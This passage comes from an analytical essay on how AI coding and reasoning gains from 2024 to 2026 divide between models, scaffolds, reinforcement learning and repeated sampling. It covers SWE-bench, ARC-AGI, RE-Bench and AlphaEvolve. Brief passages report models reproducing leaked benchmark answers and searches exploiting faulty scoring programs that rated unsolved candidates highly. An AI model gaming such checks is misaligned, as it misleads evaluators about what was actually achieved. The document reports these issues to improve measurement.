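1. The model reads the issue and a list of the project's files, and picks out suspicious ones. A vector search adds others. The model then sees an outline of each file and narrows its choice to particular functions or lines.
2. The model writes several candidate patches for those places.
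3. The model writes tests meant to reproduce the bug. Software runs these and the project's existing tests on the candidates, ranks them and submits the best.

Agentless solved 32% of SWE-bench Lite, the highest score of any open-source system at the time, at $0.70 per task. Xia and colleagues argued that agents that chose their own steps could take 30 or 40 turns, were poor at recognising misleading feedback and carried early mistakes into later steps. SWE-agent's records support this. When GPT-4 Turbo tried to edit a file, it eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but after one failed edit it recovered only 57.2% of the time. Chains of failed edits accounted for 23% of its unsolved tasks on Lite.

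Besides following fixed steps, Agentless wrote several patches and used tests to choose between them, whereas SWE-agent submitted one. Agentless's higher score therefore reflects the extra attempts and test-based selection as well as the fixed steps.

The fixed order also means that Agentless cannot return to an earlier step if all its patches fail, as *PatchPilot* (2025) points out. This limitation seems to have mattered more as models improved. Guo and colleagues list GPT-4o at 38.8% on Verified in Agentless and 23.2% in SWE-agent. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Agentless scored 50.8% and OpenHands, a freer agent, scored 53.0%. PatchPilot, which keeps a planned workflow but revises failed patches, scored 53.6% with the same model. Those three scores are too close to rank on 500 tasks, but Agentless no longer had a clear lead.

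### How mini-SWE-agent came close to elaborate systems

mini-SWE-agent drops SWE-agent's special commands and gives the model an ordinary command line in a simple loop. SWE-bench's developers use it to compare models on equal terms, and say they do not tune it for higher scores. Guo and colleagues put its length at roughly 100 lines of Python. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, gives about 9,000, and the smaller figure probably covers only the central loop.

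The table shows four Claude models' scores on SWE-bench Verified. The Opus 4.5 scores come from Guo and colleagues, and the rest come from Hu and colleagues' comparison of leaderboard results.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent | OpenHands | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 62.4% | 66.4% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 69.0% | 70.4% | 72.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | | | 73.2% |
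| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | | 77.6% | |

OpenHands, which adds a file editor, a web browser and a Python environment, scored 13.6 points higher than mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but less than a point higher with Opus 4.5. Some of this decline is expected, because a better model leaves fewer failures to fix. But OpenHands' advantage also shrank in relative terms, from 29% fewer failures than mini-SWE-agent with the older model to 3% fewer with the newer one.

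The most likely reason is that SWE-agent and OpenHands made up for weaknesses that later models didn't have. A model that can reliably make multi-line edits from the command line gains little from a special editor. Hu and colleagues also suggest that developers may have trained newer models on this kind of task, which would make those models less dependent on a scaffold.

The Tools scaffold fits this account less well. It had 22% fewer failures than mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and still had 17% fewer with Opus 4. Not all recent models do well in open-source scaffolds, either. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite scores for Grok 4 of 58.6% in SWE-agent and 72% to 75% in its developer's own scaffold.

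### How much of the rise came from models

GPT-4o's reported scores on SWE-bench Verified differ by 15.6 points between the worst scaffold and the best. Changing the model while keeping the scaffold fixed made a larger difference. Moving from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4 with the Tools scaffold added 24.2 points in about seven months, and moving from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 with mini-SWE-agent added 24.0 points in nine months.

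The leaderboard has scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4 in both the mini-SWE-agent and Tools scaffolds. Going from 3.7 Sonnet in mini-SWE-agent to Opus 4 in Tools raises the score by 20.4 points. Switching to Tools accounts for 51% of that gain if the scaffold is changed before the model, and 27% if it is changed after.

These figures are rough, because leaderboard entries differ in more than their labels:

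- Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores appear to range over 20 points by scaffold, from 33.6% to 53.6%, but the lowest used the June 2024 version of the model and most of the others used the October version.
- Guo and colleagues put Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 in one group, so the range they give for it includes a change of model.
- Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent with extended reasoning and 74.4% with a medium amount.
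- SWE-bench's developers warn that results from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent may not be comparable.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, avoided most of these problems by running 17 models in one simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. Their results include several models from the GPT-4 era:

| Model | Score on Verified |
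|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 17.1% |
| GPT-4o | 20.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 26.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 33.1% |
| o1 | 34.2% |

The two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 6 points apart, which suggests that the model update explains a fair part of the 20-point range that seemed to come from scaffolds.

The table's 2024 results support the forecasters. Replacing GPT-4 Turbo with the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the simple scaffold added 16 points. Moving GPT-4o from that scaffold to Agentless added 18, based on Agentless's best reported score. Andrew Ng had said that agents might bring more progress that year than the next generation of models, and on this benchmark agents and newer models contributed about equally.

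That balance did not last. By June 2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent, 62 points more than GPT-4o had scored in Pimpale and colleagues' scaffold. The two scaffolds differ, but both are simple, so most of the gain must have come from newer models and the longer reasoning that developers trained them to do.

Running GPT-4 or GPT-4o in the best scaffolds of 2026 would test the forecasts more directly, but Guo and colleagues' compilation has no such run. Its highest GPT-4o score is 38.8%. Later scaffolds might raise that score, but they would have to add 14 points to match Claude 3.7 Sonnet in mini-SWE-agent.

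### The forecast of Pimpale and colleagues

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted how far scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise by January 2026. They first fitted a straight line relating a leading model's release date to its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that rating to the benchmark score. The predicted score is σ(e(ct + d) + f), where t is the release date, σ is the S-shaped function, and c, d, e and f are estimated from the data.

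The researchers made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. The low forecast used only results from their own simple scaffold. The high forecast added the best results from public leaderboards, where scaffolds often used more compute per task and instructions written for the benchmark. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

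| | Forecast for January 2026 | Best result by then |
|---|---|---|
| Low elicitation | 54% | 76.8% (Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent) |
| High elicitation | 87% | 80.9% (Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's scaffold) |
| Gap | 33 points | 4.1 points |

The high forecast was 6 points too high, which is respectable for a forecast made a year ahead, but the low forecast was about 23 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method ignored recent advances in reasoning and might be too conservative. Their scaffold, which stopped after 50 messages, may also have been weaker than mini-SWE-agent. The October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 16 points lower with it than with the Tools scaffold, which is also fairly simple. A better simple scaffold could therefore explain much of the low forecast's error.

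The gap between the two forecasts shows that Pimpale and colleagues expected good elicitation to add 33 points in January 2026, slightly more than it had added for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's own scaffold added about 4 points for Opus 4.5. The forecasters were nearly right about how good the best agents would be, but that performance depended much less on an elaborate scaffold than they had expected.

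They also expected the best score to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% range from October 2025 to September 2027. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* lists Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.6, at 81.42%. Codesota's *SWE-bench* lists Opus 4.7 at 87.6% in April 2026, but it is unreliable and gives Opus 4.5 a score 3 points below Anthropic's figure. If 87.6% is right, the 87% forecast for January came true about three months late.

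### Faulty tests and leaked answers

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified, the benchmark it had helped create. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required a specific function name that the issue never mentioned, and others checked for features the issue did not request.

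That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. An agent that failed all of them could score no higher than 84%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also describes the benchmark as flawed but estimates a lower error rate of 5% to 10%.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the issue did not clearly call for. The model's reasoning included details from the project's later release notes, where that parameter appears. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the issue for at least some tasks.

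Leaked answers distort estimates of how much of the improvement came from models and how much from tooling. They raise the scores of newer models, so some of the 24-point gains with a fixed scaffold may come from memorization. They may also make scaffolds look less useful, because a model that has memorized the repair needs little help finding the fault. The GPT-4o comparison is less affected, since every scaffold used a model that had memorized much the same answers. But nobody has measured how much leaked answers contributed to the later scores.

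Passing the tests is also a lower standard than producing code that people would use. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing patches written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR notes that the agents could not revise their patches after feedback, as a human programmer could, so better elicitation might make some of the rejected patches acceptable.

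OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro instead, where it found fewer and milder signs of leaked answers. The benchmark's public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). CAIS runs every model in the same plain command-line scaffold so that differences in score come from the models.

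## 2024 to 2026: the unhobbling forecast and the gains that came through training

Much of the later rise on SWE-bench came from models that developers had trained to reason for longer and act as agents. Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI employee, had predicted such gains in *Situational Awareness* that June and called them "unhobbling". He argued that simple, fixable limits kept models from using abilities they already had. His forecast became one of the best-known arguments that existing models had a large capability overhang, but much of what he counted as unhobbling involved changing the model.

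### What Aschenbrenner forecast

Aschenbrenner divided progress into three parts. The first was training compute, which he expected to grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. The second was better algorithms, which reach the same performance with less compute, and he expected these to add another half an order of magnitude a year. Together the two would multiply "effective compute" by ten each year. His best guess was an increase of about five orders of magnitude over GPT-4 by the end of 2027, similar to the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

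He expected further gains from unhobbling. He gave no yearly rate for these and called them the hardest part to quantify, but judged them to be at least roughly as large as the gains from compute or algorithms. He expected unhobbling to turn chatbots into agents by 2027. Such an agent would resemble a "drop-in remote worker" that joins a company, reads its documents and spends weeks on a project alone. He also warned that unhobbling might not go that far, which would leave people with expert chatbots.

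The table lists what he counted. The last two rows were gains he expected, and the others had already begun.

| Kind of unhobbling | His evidence or expectation | Model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | People rated a small model with it as highly as one over 100 times larger without it | changed |
| Chain-of-thought prompts | Worth over 10 times more compute on maths and reasoning | fixed |
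| Scaffolding | GPT-3.5 in a scaffold beat plain GPT-4 on HumanEval | fixed |
| Tools | ChatGPT could browse the web and run code | fixed, unless training teaches their use |
| Longer context | From 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to over a million in Gemini 1.5 Pro | changed |
| Other post-training | GPT-4 rose from about 50% to 72% on MATH, a set of competition problems | changed |
| Thinking for longer | Millions of tokens on a project instead of hundreds | changed |
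| Using a computer as a person does | Joining calls, sending messages and using ordinary apps | changed, with software to pass on the model's actions |

Only the prompts and scaffolds clearly leave the weights unchanged. He also cited a rise in scores on METR's agent tasks from 5% to nearly 40%, but most of that gain came from post-training.

Thinking for longer was potentially the largest gain on the list. Aschenbrenner reckoned that GPT-4 could reason coherently for only a few hundred tokens, equivalent to a person thinking for a few minutes. Research on the board game Hex had found that extra computing during play could substitute for training compute. He estimated that if language models behaved similarly, using 10,000 times more tokens might help as much as 1,000 times more training compute. He thought "a small amount of RL" (reinforcement learning) might be enough to teach a model to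 plan and correct its errors, and wrote in a footnote that this would take "a new kind of training". He therefore expected this gain to come from training the model further rather than from better software around a fixed one.

### What reasoning models changed

OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. Its training rewarded long chains of thought that ended in correct answers. AutoGPT had prompted GPT-4 to criticise its own actions, and ReAct had shown models worked examples of thinking before acting. Reinforcement learning made these habits more likely when they helped, and programmers did not have to specify when to use them.

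Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates the gain from reasoning training by calculating how much training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. The calculation uses an S-shaped curve fitted to the training compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's models. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute, although reasoning training probably added less than 20%.

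They found a similar gain, around tenfold, between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Because Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, they could also separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer thinking. The two contributed about equally, so each accounts for a factor of about 3. The estimate assumes that 3.7 Sonnet is just 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

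Half of this gain came from longer thinking, which leaves the weights fixed, but it can't be credited to tooling alone. The comparison gave the extra thinking time only to a model that developers had trained to use it, so it does not show what 3.5 Sonnet would have gained from the same number of tokens.

### From a prompt for reflection to a trained habit

Reflection is a technique that moved from the prompt into the weights. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash answer 500 problems from MATH. They then told it that its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct any, without revealing whether the answer was right. This is harder than the HotpotQA test on which Reflexion did well, where the agent learned after each attempt whether it had succeeded.

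The untrained model got worse. It corrected some wrong answers but made more than three times as many right ones wrong. Self-Refine, a more careful set of prompts, avoided most of the damage but still didn't help.

Ordinary fine-tuning on examples of corrections did little better, because the model mostly learned to leave its answers alone. Simply rewarding a correct second answer failed for a similar reason. A model can earn that reward by getting the first answer right and repeating it, so it need not learn to correct anything. The researchers' method, SCoRe, avoids this in two stages:

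1. Training rewards correct second answers while penalising any change in how the model writes its first answers. The model can improve its score only by revising.
2. Training then rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second, α(r₂ − r₁). Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the size of the bonus.

If α is 2, for example, a right answer after a wrong one gets a reward of 3, and a right answer after a right one gets 1. Two wrong answers get 0, and a wrong answer after a right one gets −2.

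| | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, simple prompt | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Untrained, Self-Refine | 52.8% | 51.8% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| Fine-tuned on corrections | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The last two columns are shares of all problems. In one case, the trained model had to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It first answered 1. After the prompt, it replaced 8 with 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7, and got the right answer, 3.

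SCoRe's second answers scored 11.8 points higher than the untrained model's first answers. Better first answers account for 7.4 of these points and reflection for 4.4. The gain over the untrained model's second answers was 23 points, but that figure overstates the gain because asking the untrained model to try again made its answers worse, and nobody would keep using a prompt that did that. Reflection mattered more on HumanEval, where a second attempt added 3.0 points to a different Gemini model's score before training and 12.2 after.

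The trained model still needed a prompt to try again. *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025) describes a related method that rewards a written reflection if the next attempt succeeds. Reasoning models, by contrast, can recheck a step and return to an earlier one within a single answer.

### The training gain with the tools held constant

The same thing happened to the agent loop. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) kept a scaffold modelled on SWE-agent and trained Qwen2.5-72B, an openly available model, inside it. They used 7,249 software tasks from outside SWE-bench Verified.

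They first ran the untrained model ten times on each task and fine-tuned it on the attempts that passed the tests, leaving out steps with badly formatted commands. Then they began reinforcement learning, again with ten attempts per task. An attempt earned 1 if its patch passed and 0 if it failed, minus a penalty for taking too many steps. Each attempt's weight in training was its reward minus the average reward for that task's ten attempts, divided by their standard deviation. If two of ten attempts succeed and none is too long, each success gets a weight of (1 − 0.2)/0.4, or 2, and each failure gets −0.5. Training on these weights makes the model more likely to act as it did in the successes.

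| | One attempt | At least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.4% | 31.0% |
| After fine-tuning | 20.5% | 43.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 54.6% |
| After more, with longer inputs and more steps | 39.0% | 58.4% |

Training added 27.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, three to four times what SWE-agent's interface had added to GPT-4 Turbo on the easier SWE-bench Lite. The baseline was weak, though, mainly because the untrained model formatted commands badly. A more forgiving scaffold might have produced some of the 9 points that came from fine-tuning.

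On Verified, one attempt by the trained model beat the best of ten by the untrained one. But on newer tasks from May and June 2025, the untrained model solved 40.0% and 36.6% at least once in ten attempts, while the trained model solved 35.0% and 31.7% in one attempt. The untrained model could evidently solve many of these tasks some of the time, though choosing the successful attempt would have required a perfect verifier.

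*ReTool* (2025) reports a gain of similar size in mathematics. Fine-tuning on examples that used a code interpreter brought Qwen2.5-32B to 40.9% on the 30-problem 2024 AIME, and reinforcement learning with the same interpreter raised that to 67.0%. Reinforcement learning without an interpreter reached only 40.0%, so the tool helped a great deal once the model had learned to use it.

By 2026, developers were training models inside scaffolds. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes reinforcement learning inside OpenHands, with 64 attempts at each of 16 tasks in every batch. Training on the fixed steps of Agentless also improved the model in scaffolds that gave it more freedom to choose its steps. Such training helps explain why elaborate scaffolds added so little to recent models. In an August 2025 article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Ho and Denain expected the same to happen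 to teams of agents, many of which still relied on "fancy prompts".

### How the forecast has fared

An audit published in June 2025, a year after the essay, found compute, algorithms and unhobbling all roughly on schedule. For unhobbling, it reviewed a year of published techniques and estimated that those applied in training typically gave 2 to 5 times more effective compute, and that scaffolds and tools gave another 1 to 3 times when they worked. Its overall estimate for unhobbling was 0.56 orders of magnitude a year, with a range of 0.2 to 0.9.

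The audit compared this with a target of half an order of magnitude a year, which Aschenbrenner had not set for unhobbling. It also converted score gains into compute gains too readily. One of its main examples was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% through reinforcement learning. The score increased 4.5-fold, but the equivalent increase in compute could be much larger or smaller than that. The audit acknowledged that its conversion was not rigorous. Even on its own figures, training contributed more than tooling, since the logarithmic midpoints of its ranges are about 3.2 for training and 1.7 for tooling.

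A broader assessment followed in March 2026, using Claude to compare the essay's predictions with evidence from the web and Gemini to criticise the results. It rated AI revenue as the clearest miss, at $60 billion a year for the leading company against a forecast of $100 billion by mid-2026. Readers called this harsh because the deadline had not arrived and the figure was within a factor of two. The larger weakness for judging unhobbling is that it's impossible to tell from overall progress in capabilities whether the gains came from software or training.

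Later evidence on compute is mixed. At Aschenbrenner's forecast rate of half an order of magnitude a year, leading models would have used about 18 times GPT-4's training compute after two and a half years. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most used less than 3 times as much, although the very largest training runs grew faster than he expected. Leading models kept improving partly because new post-training methods cut the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance to roughly a tenth. Unhobbling therefore made up for some of the missing compute, but through training that changed the models' weights.

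Aschenbrenner's estimate for algorithms implies that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every seven months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, collects three estimates of between six and eight months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much faster rate of 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, which is a halving about every two months. It tracks the least compute that any model has used to reach a given benchmark score. A model can reach that score through better post-training, so the estimate probably includes some of what Aschenbrenner called unhobbling.

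As of December 2026, leading models reason before they answer, operate computers and carry out long software projects. They are much closer to the agent Aschenbrenner forecast than to the chatbots of 2024. They are not yet drop-in replacements for remote workers in general, but his forecast runs to the end of 2027.

### Whether unhobbling can be measured

Critics in 2024 objected that Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude had no clear unit, since he applied them to compute, algorithms and ability alike. One also argued that the idea of unhobbling was hard to refute, because if a model failed at something a high-school student could do, Aschenbrenner could say it had the raw intelligence but was still hobbled. The same critic noted that longer context and post-training involve training a model further rather than unlocking an old one.

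Defenders replied that the unit for unhobbling was, in effect, compute-equivalent gain. That unit is coherent, but using it does not make the estimates reliable. The estimate for LATS on HotpotQA had ranged from about 25 to 4,800, depending on the comparison. Aschenbrenner himself thought unhobbling was hard to put on the same scale as compute.

Another sceptic thought the proposal for longer reasoning restated the problem without explaining how a model would stay on track. In December 2024, after OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, the sceptic conceded that more thinking time seemed to improve reasoning.

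### Unlocked ability or new ability

Aschenbrenner's defenders can argue that reinforcement learning drew out ability the base model already had. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that the base model could already produce the reasoning seen in models trained this way, and that the training made good reasoning more frequent. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, could add new reasoning patterns. An April 2026 survey, *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models*, still describes the base model's limits as "largely unbreached".

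Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They had a base model write solutions to maths problems while a counterpart trained to reason ran alongside. Where the two disagreed about the next token, software identified the kind of reasoning step the trained model was about to take, such as checking a result, and nudged the base model's internal activity towards it. Nudging only about 5% to 12% of tokens recovered about 76% of the performance gap between the base models and versions trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% of the gap between base and distilled models.

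This method leaves the base model's weights fixed but relies on a trained model to decide when to intervene, so it is poor evidence that tooling alone could have drawn out the ability, even though it is good evidence that the ability was latent. For example, *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) identified a pattern in a base model's activity that made its reasoning-trained version go back and reconsider a step. Strengthening the same pattern in the base model did not have that effect.

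Training may also add some ability, at least for agents. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a small Qwen model to search for answers. They gave the trained and untrained versions 64 attempts each at every question, with up to five searches per attempt. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the trained model solved 81 at least once and the untrained model solved 77. The trained model solved five questions that the untrained model never did, and failed one that the untrained model solved. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time.

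Zhai and colleagues attribute the effect to searches that build on one another, but there were also five gains and one loss on questions with two independent searches. That result weakens the evidence for their explanation, though the two sets of questions together are stronger evidence that training added something. On maths problems without tools, the trained and untrained models both solved 84 out of 100. Even a clear difference would not prove that the ability was entirely new, because the untrained model might solve a question on a later attempt after missing it 64 times.

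Aschenbrenner was therefore largely right that models in 2024 had more ability than they showed and that reinforcement learning could bring it out. The forecast gives much less support to the idea that software could do the same for a fixed model. Prompts for reflection failed on the same model and problems where training worked, and Golubev and colleagues more than tripled a model's score without improving its tools. Most of the gains from reasoning and agent training since o1 do not count as tooling under the rule that a change in weights counts as training.

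## 2024 to 2026: repeated attempts, search and automatic checking

Giving a fixed model more tries at a task can greatly improve its results. The gain depends on whether the model fails by chance or because it can't do the task, and on whether a verifier can recognise a success.

### What extra attempts are worth

If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.2 and k = 10, that is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. Without a verifier to identify a correct answer, a random pick from the ten still has a 20% chance of being correct.

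The 89% also assumes p is the same for every task. Suppose instead the model has a 50% chance on 40% of the tasks and no chance on the rest. One attempt still scores 20% on average, but ten attempts score only 40%, because extra tries don't help with the tasks the model can't solve.

Verifiers make mistakes too. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of being right, and a verifier accepts every right answer but also 10% of the wrong ones. Of the answers it accepts, 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 71%, are right. If the software submits any accepted answer, more attempts can't raise the score above 71%. On a harder task, where each attempt has a 2% chance of being right, the ceiling is 17%. Verifier errors therefore lower the ceiling most on hard tasks, where people most want extra attempts.

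There are several ways to use the attempts:

- Best-of-k keeps whichever of k attempts the verifier scores highest. The simple retries that beat elaborate agents on HumanEval were a cheaper version, since they stopped at the first program to pass.
- Majority voting submits the most common answer and needs no verifier. It helps if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If the right answer turns up 30% of the time and one wrong answer 40%, more votes make the error more likely.
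- Tree search, as in LATS, scores unfinished attempts and continues the promising ones.
- Evolutionary search keeps a collection of programs, has the model modify some of them, and runs another program to score the results.

### ARC-AGI and 8,000 programs per puzzle

ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 5,000 Python programs per puzzle, each an attempt at the rule. Software ran the programs on the example pairs and picked the 12 most promising. He then showed GPT-4o the output of those 12, and it wrote about 3,000 revisions. He chose which three answers to submit by a vote among the programs that got every example right.

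Greenblatt reported in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024) that his method solved 50% of 100 public test puzzles, with a standard error of 5 points. The previous best on a similarly difficult set was 34%, but he used over 1,000 times as much computing per puzzle as earlier work. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, lists a score of 43% for a version with 2,048 programs per puzzle.

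Before revision, each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 points, so another 10 points would take about ten times as many programs. The formula helps explain why such gains come slowly. With k attempts, a model will probably solve the puzzles on which its chance of success per attempt is well above 1/k and miss those on which it is well below. Doubling k adds only the puzzles just below that threshold, which here were about 3% of the total.

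The design of the tooling mattered as well as the number of attempts. The score was 37% before revision and 50% after it. Greenblatt estimated that his simplest prompt would have needed 43,000 programs to reach 37%. Without revision, his best prompt would have needed about 100,000 programs to reach 50%. These figures extrapolate a fitted line, but they are good evidence that showing a model its program's output can help far more than another attempt without that feedback.

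Extending the same line back to a single program gives a score near zero. The line may not hold that far, but tooling clearly produced most of the 50%, a larger gain than METR measured from any new model. Greenblatt warned that heavy elicitation could greatly improve ARC-AGI scores without helping much on realistic tasks.

Newer models soon caught up. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes an evolutionary search that took the lead with a different model. In December 2024, about six months after Greenblatt's result, OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on one of the benchmark's hidden sets. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles and sampled six answers to each test puzzle, so the score does not reflect the model alone, but six samples is far fewer than Greenblatt's 8,000.

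The lead was even shorter-lived on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor. In December 2025, the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% with a system that has a model repeatedly test and refine its solutions. The cost per task rose from about $0.81 to $31. Later that month, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro matched the score for about $16 per task without Poetiq's software, though the Pro version also uses extra computation on each answer.

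### METR's best-of-k agents

*RE-Bench* is closer to real work. In it, Wijk, Lin and colleagues gave human experts and AI agents the same seven machine-learning tasks, such as making code run faster on a graphics chip. Both could score their own progress, so keeping the best of several attempts was a fair strategy.

Most of the agents' solutions scored close to zero, but a few were excellent, and agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people. Repeated short runs made the most of this speed. With a total of 2 hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts gained more from extra time. They were narrowly ahead with 8 hours, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

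METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* gives a rough idea of how many attempts a better model can replace. METR ran DeepSeek-V3 for 30 minutes at a time and took the best of two runs as its one-hour score, the best of four as its two-hour score, and so on. With 16 hours, or 32 runs, DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 with one hour. The 16-fold difference is approximate because METR used a different run length for each model. METR also left out one of the seven tasks, because models often did well on it by guessing numbers and taking the best run would have rewarded luck.

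### AlphaEvolve and simpler searches

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known evolutionary search of this kind. In 2025 it used two fixed models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop:

1. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores candidates.
2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier candidate to improve and puts it in a prompt with other successful ones.
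3. A model proposes edits.
4. The scoring program runs the edited version, and AlphaEvolve stores it with its score for use in later prompts.

For many mathematical problems, the candidates were themselves search programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* explains that this helps because each call to the model takes a lot of computation, while a search program the model has written can try huge numbers of possibilities using little computation.

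AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75% of more than 50 open mathematical problems and beat it on about 20%. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, and its faster code for one operation cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Few other results for tooling on a fixed model have such direct evidence of practical value.

AlphaEvolve's evolutionary search may have mattered less than its scoring program. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tried two much simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. One sampled programs independently and kept the best. The other showed the model earlier programs that had run successfully, chosen at random regardless of score. Each method used Gemini 2.5 Pro and cost $20 per problem.

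The second method matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four of the nine problems, probably on a much smaller budget. With the same budget as ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system that used Gemini 2.5 models, it matched or beat that system on six. So nine months after AlphaEvolve's announcement, a newer model with simpler tooling could match some but not all of its results. In the problem of arranging as many equal spheres as possible to touch a central one in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve fitted 593 and neither simple method got past 438. The simple methods also still relied on many attempts and automatic checking, so their success is evidence only against the need for the more elaborate machinery.

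How people set up a problem could matter more than the choice of search method. On one problem, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, and all three methods they tested reached 0.3482.

Other comparisons also favour less machinery. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) reports that *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) tested 30 fixed search strategies at equal budgets and found none reliably better than a simple baseline. In *AgentDiscover*'s own system, a coding agent decides which earlier attempts to revisit and when to change direction. On a task that involved speeding up a program, Claude Opus 5 used this system to get the program down to 1,016 steps for $25. The best of the other systems reached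 1,098 steps with the same model and cost up to $118. Each result is from a single run. Letting an agent direct the search was not enough on its own, since CORAL, which also does this, reached only 1,148 steps.

More intensive search also finds more faults in the verifier. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that several scoring programs from earlier research gave high scores to candidates that had not solved the problem. On a signal-processing task, their system scored 0.93 with the original scoring program and 0.79 with a corrected one.

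### Teams of agents

By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both offered agents that could hand parts of a job to other agents. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams at building 50 web applications. The score was the average share of an application's tests that passed.

| Model and reasoning effort | Single agent | Team | Cost per app, single agent | Cost per app, team |
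|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | $1.22 | $3.07 |
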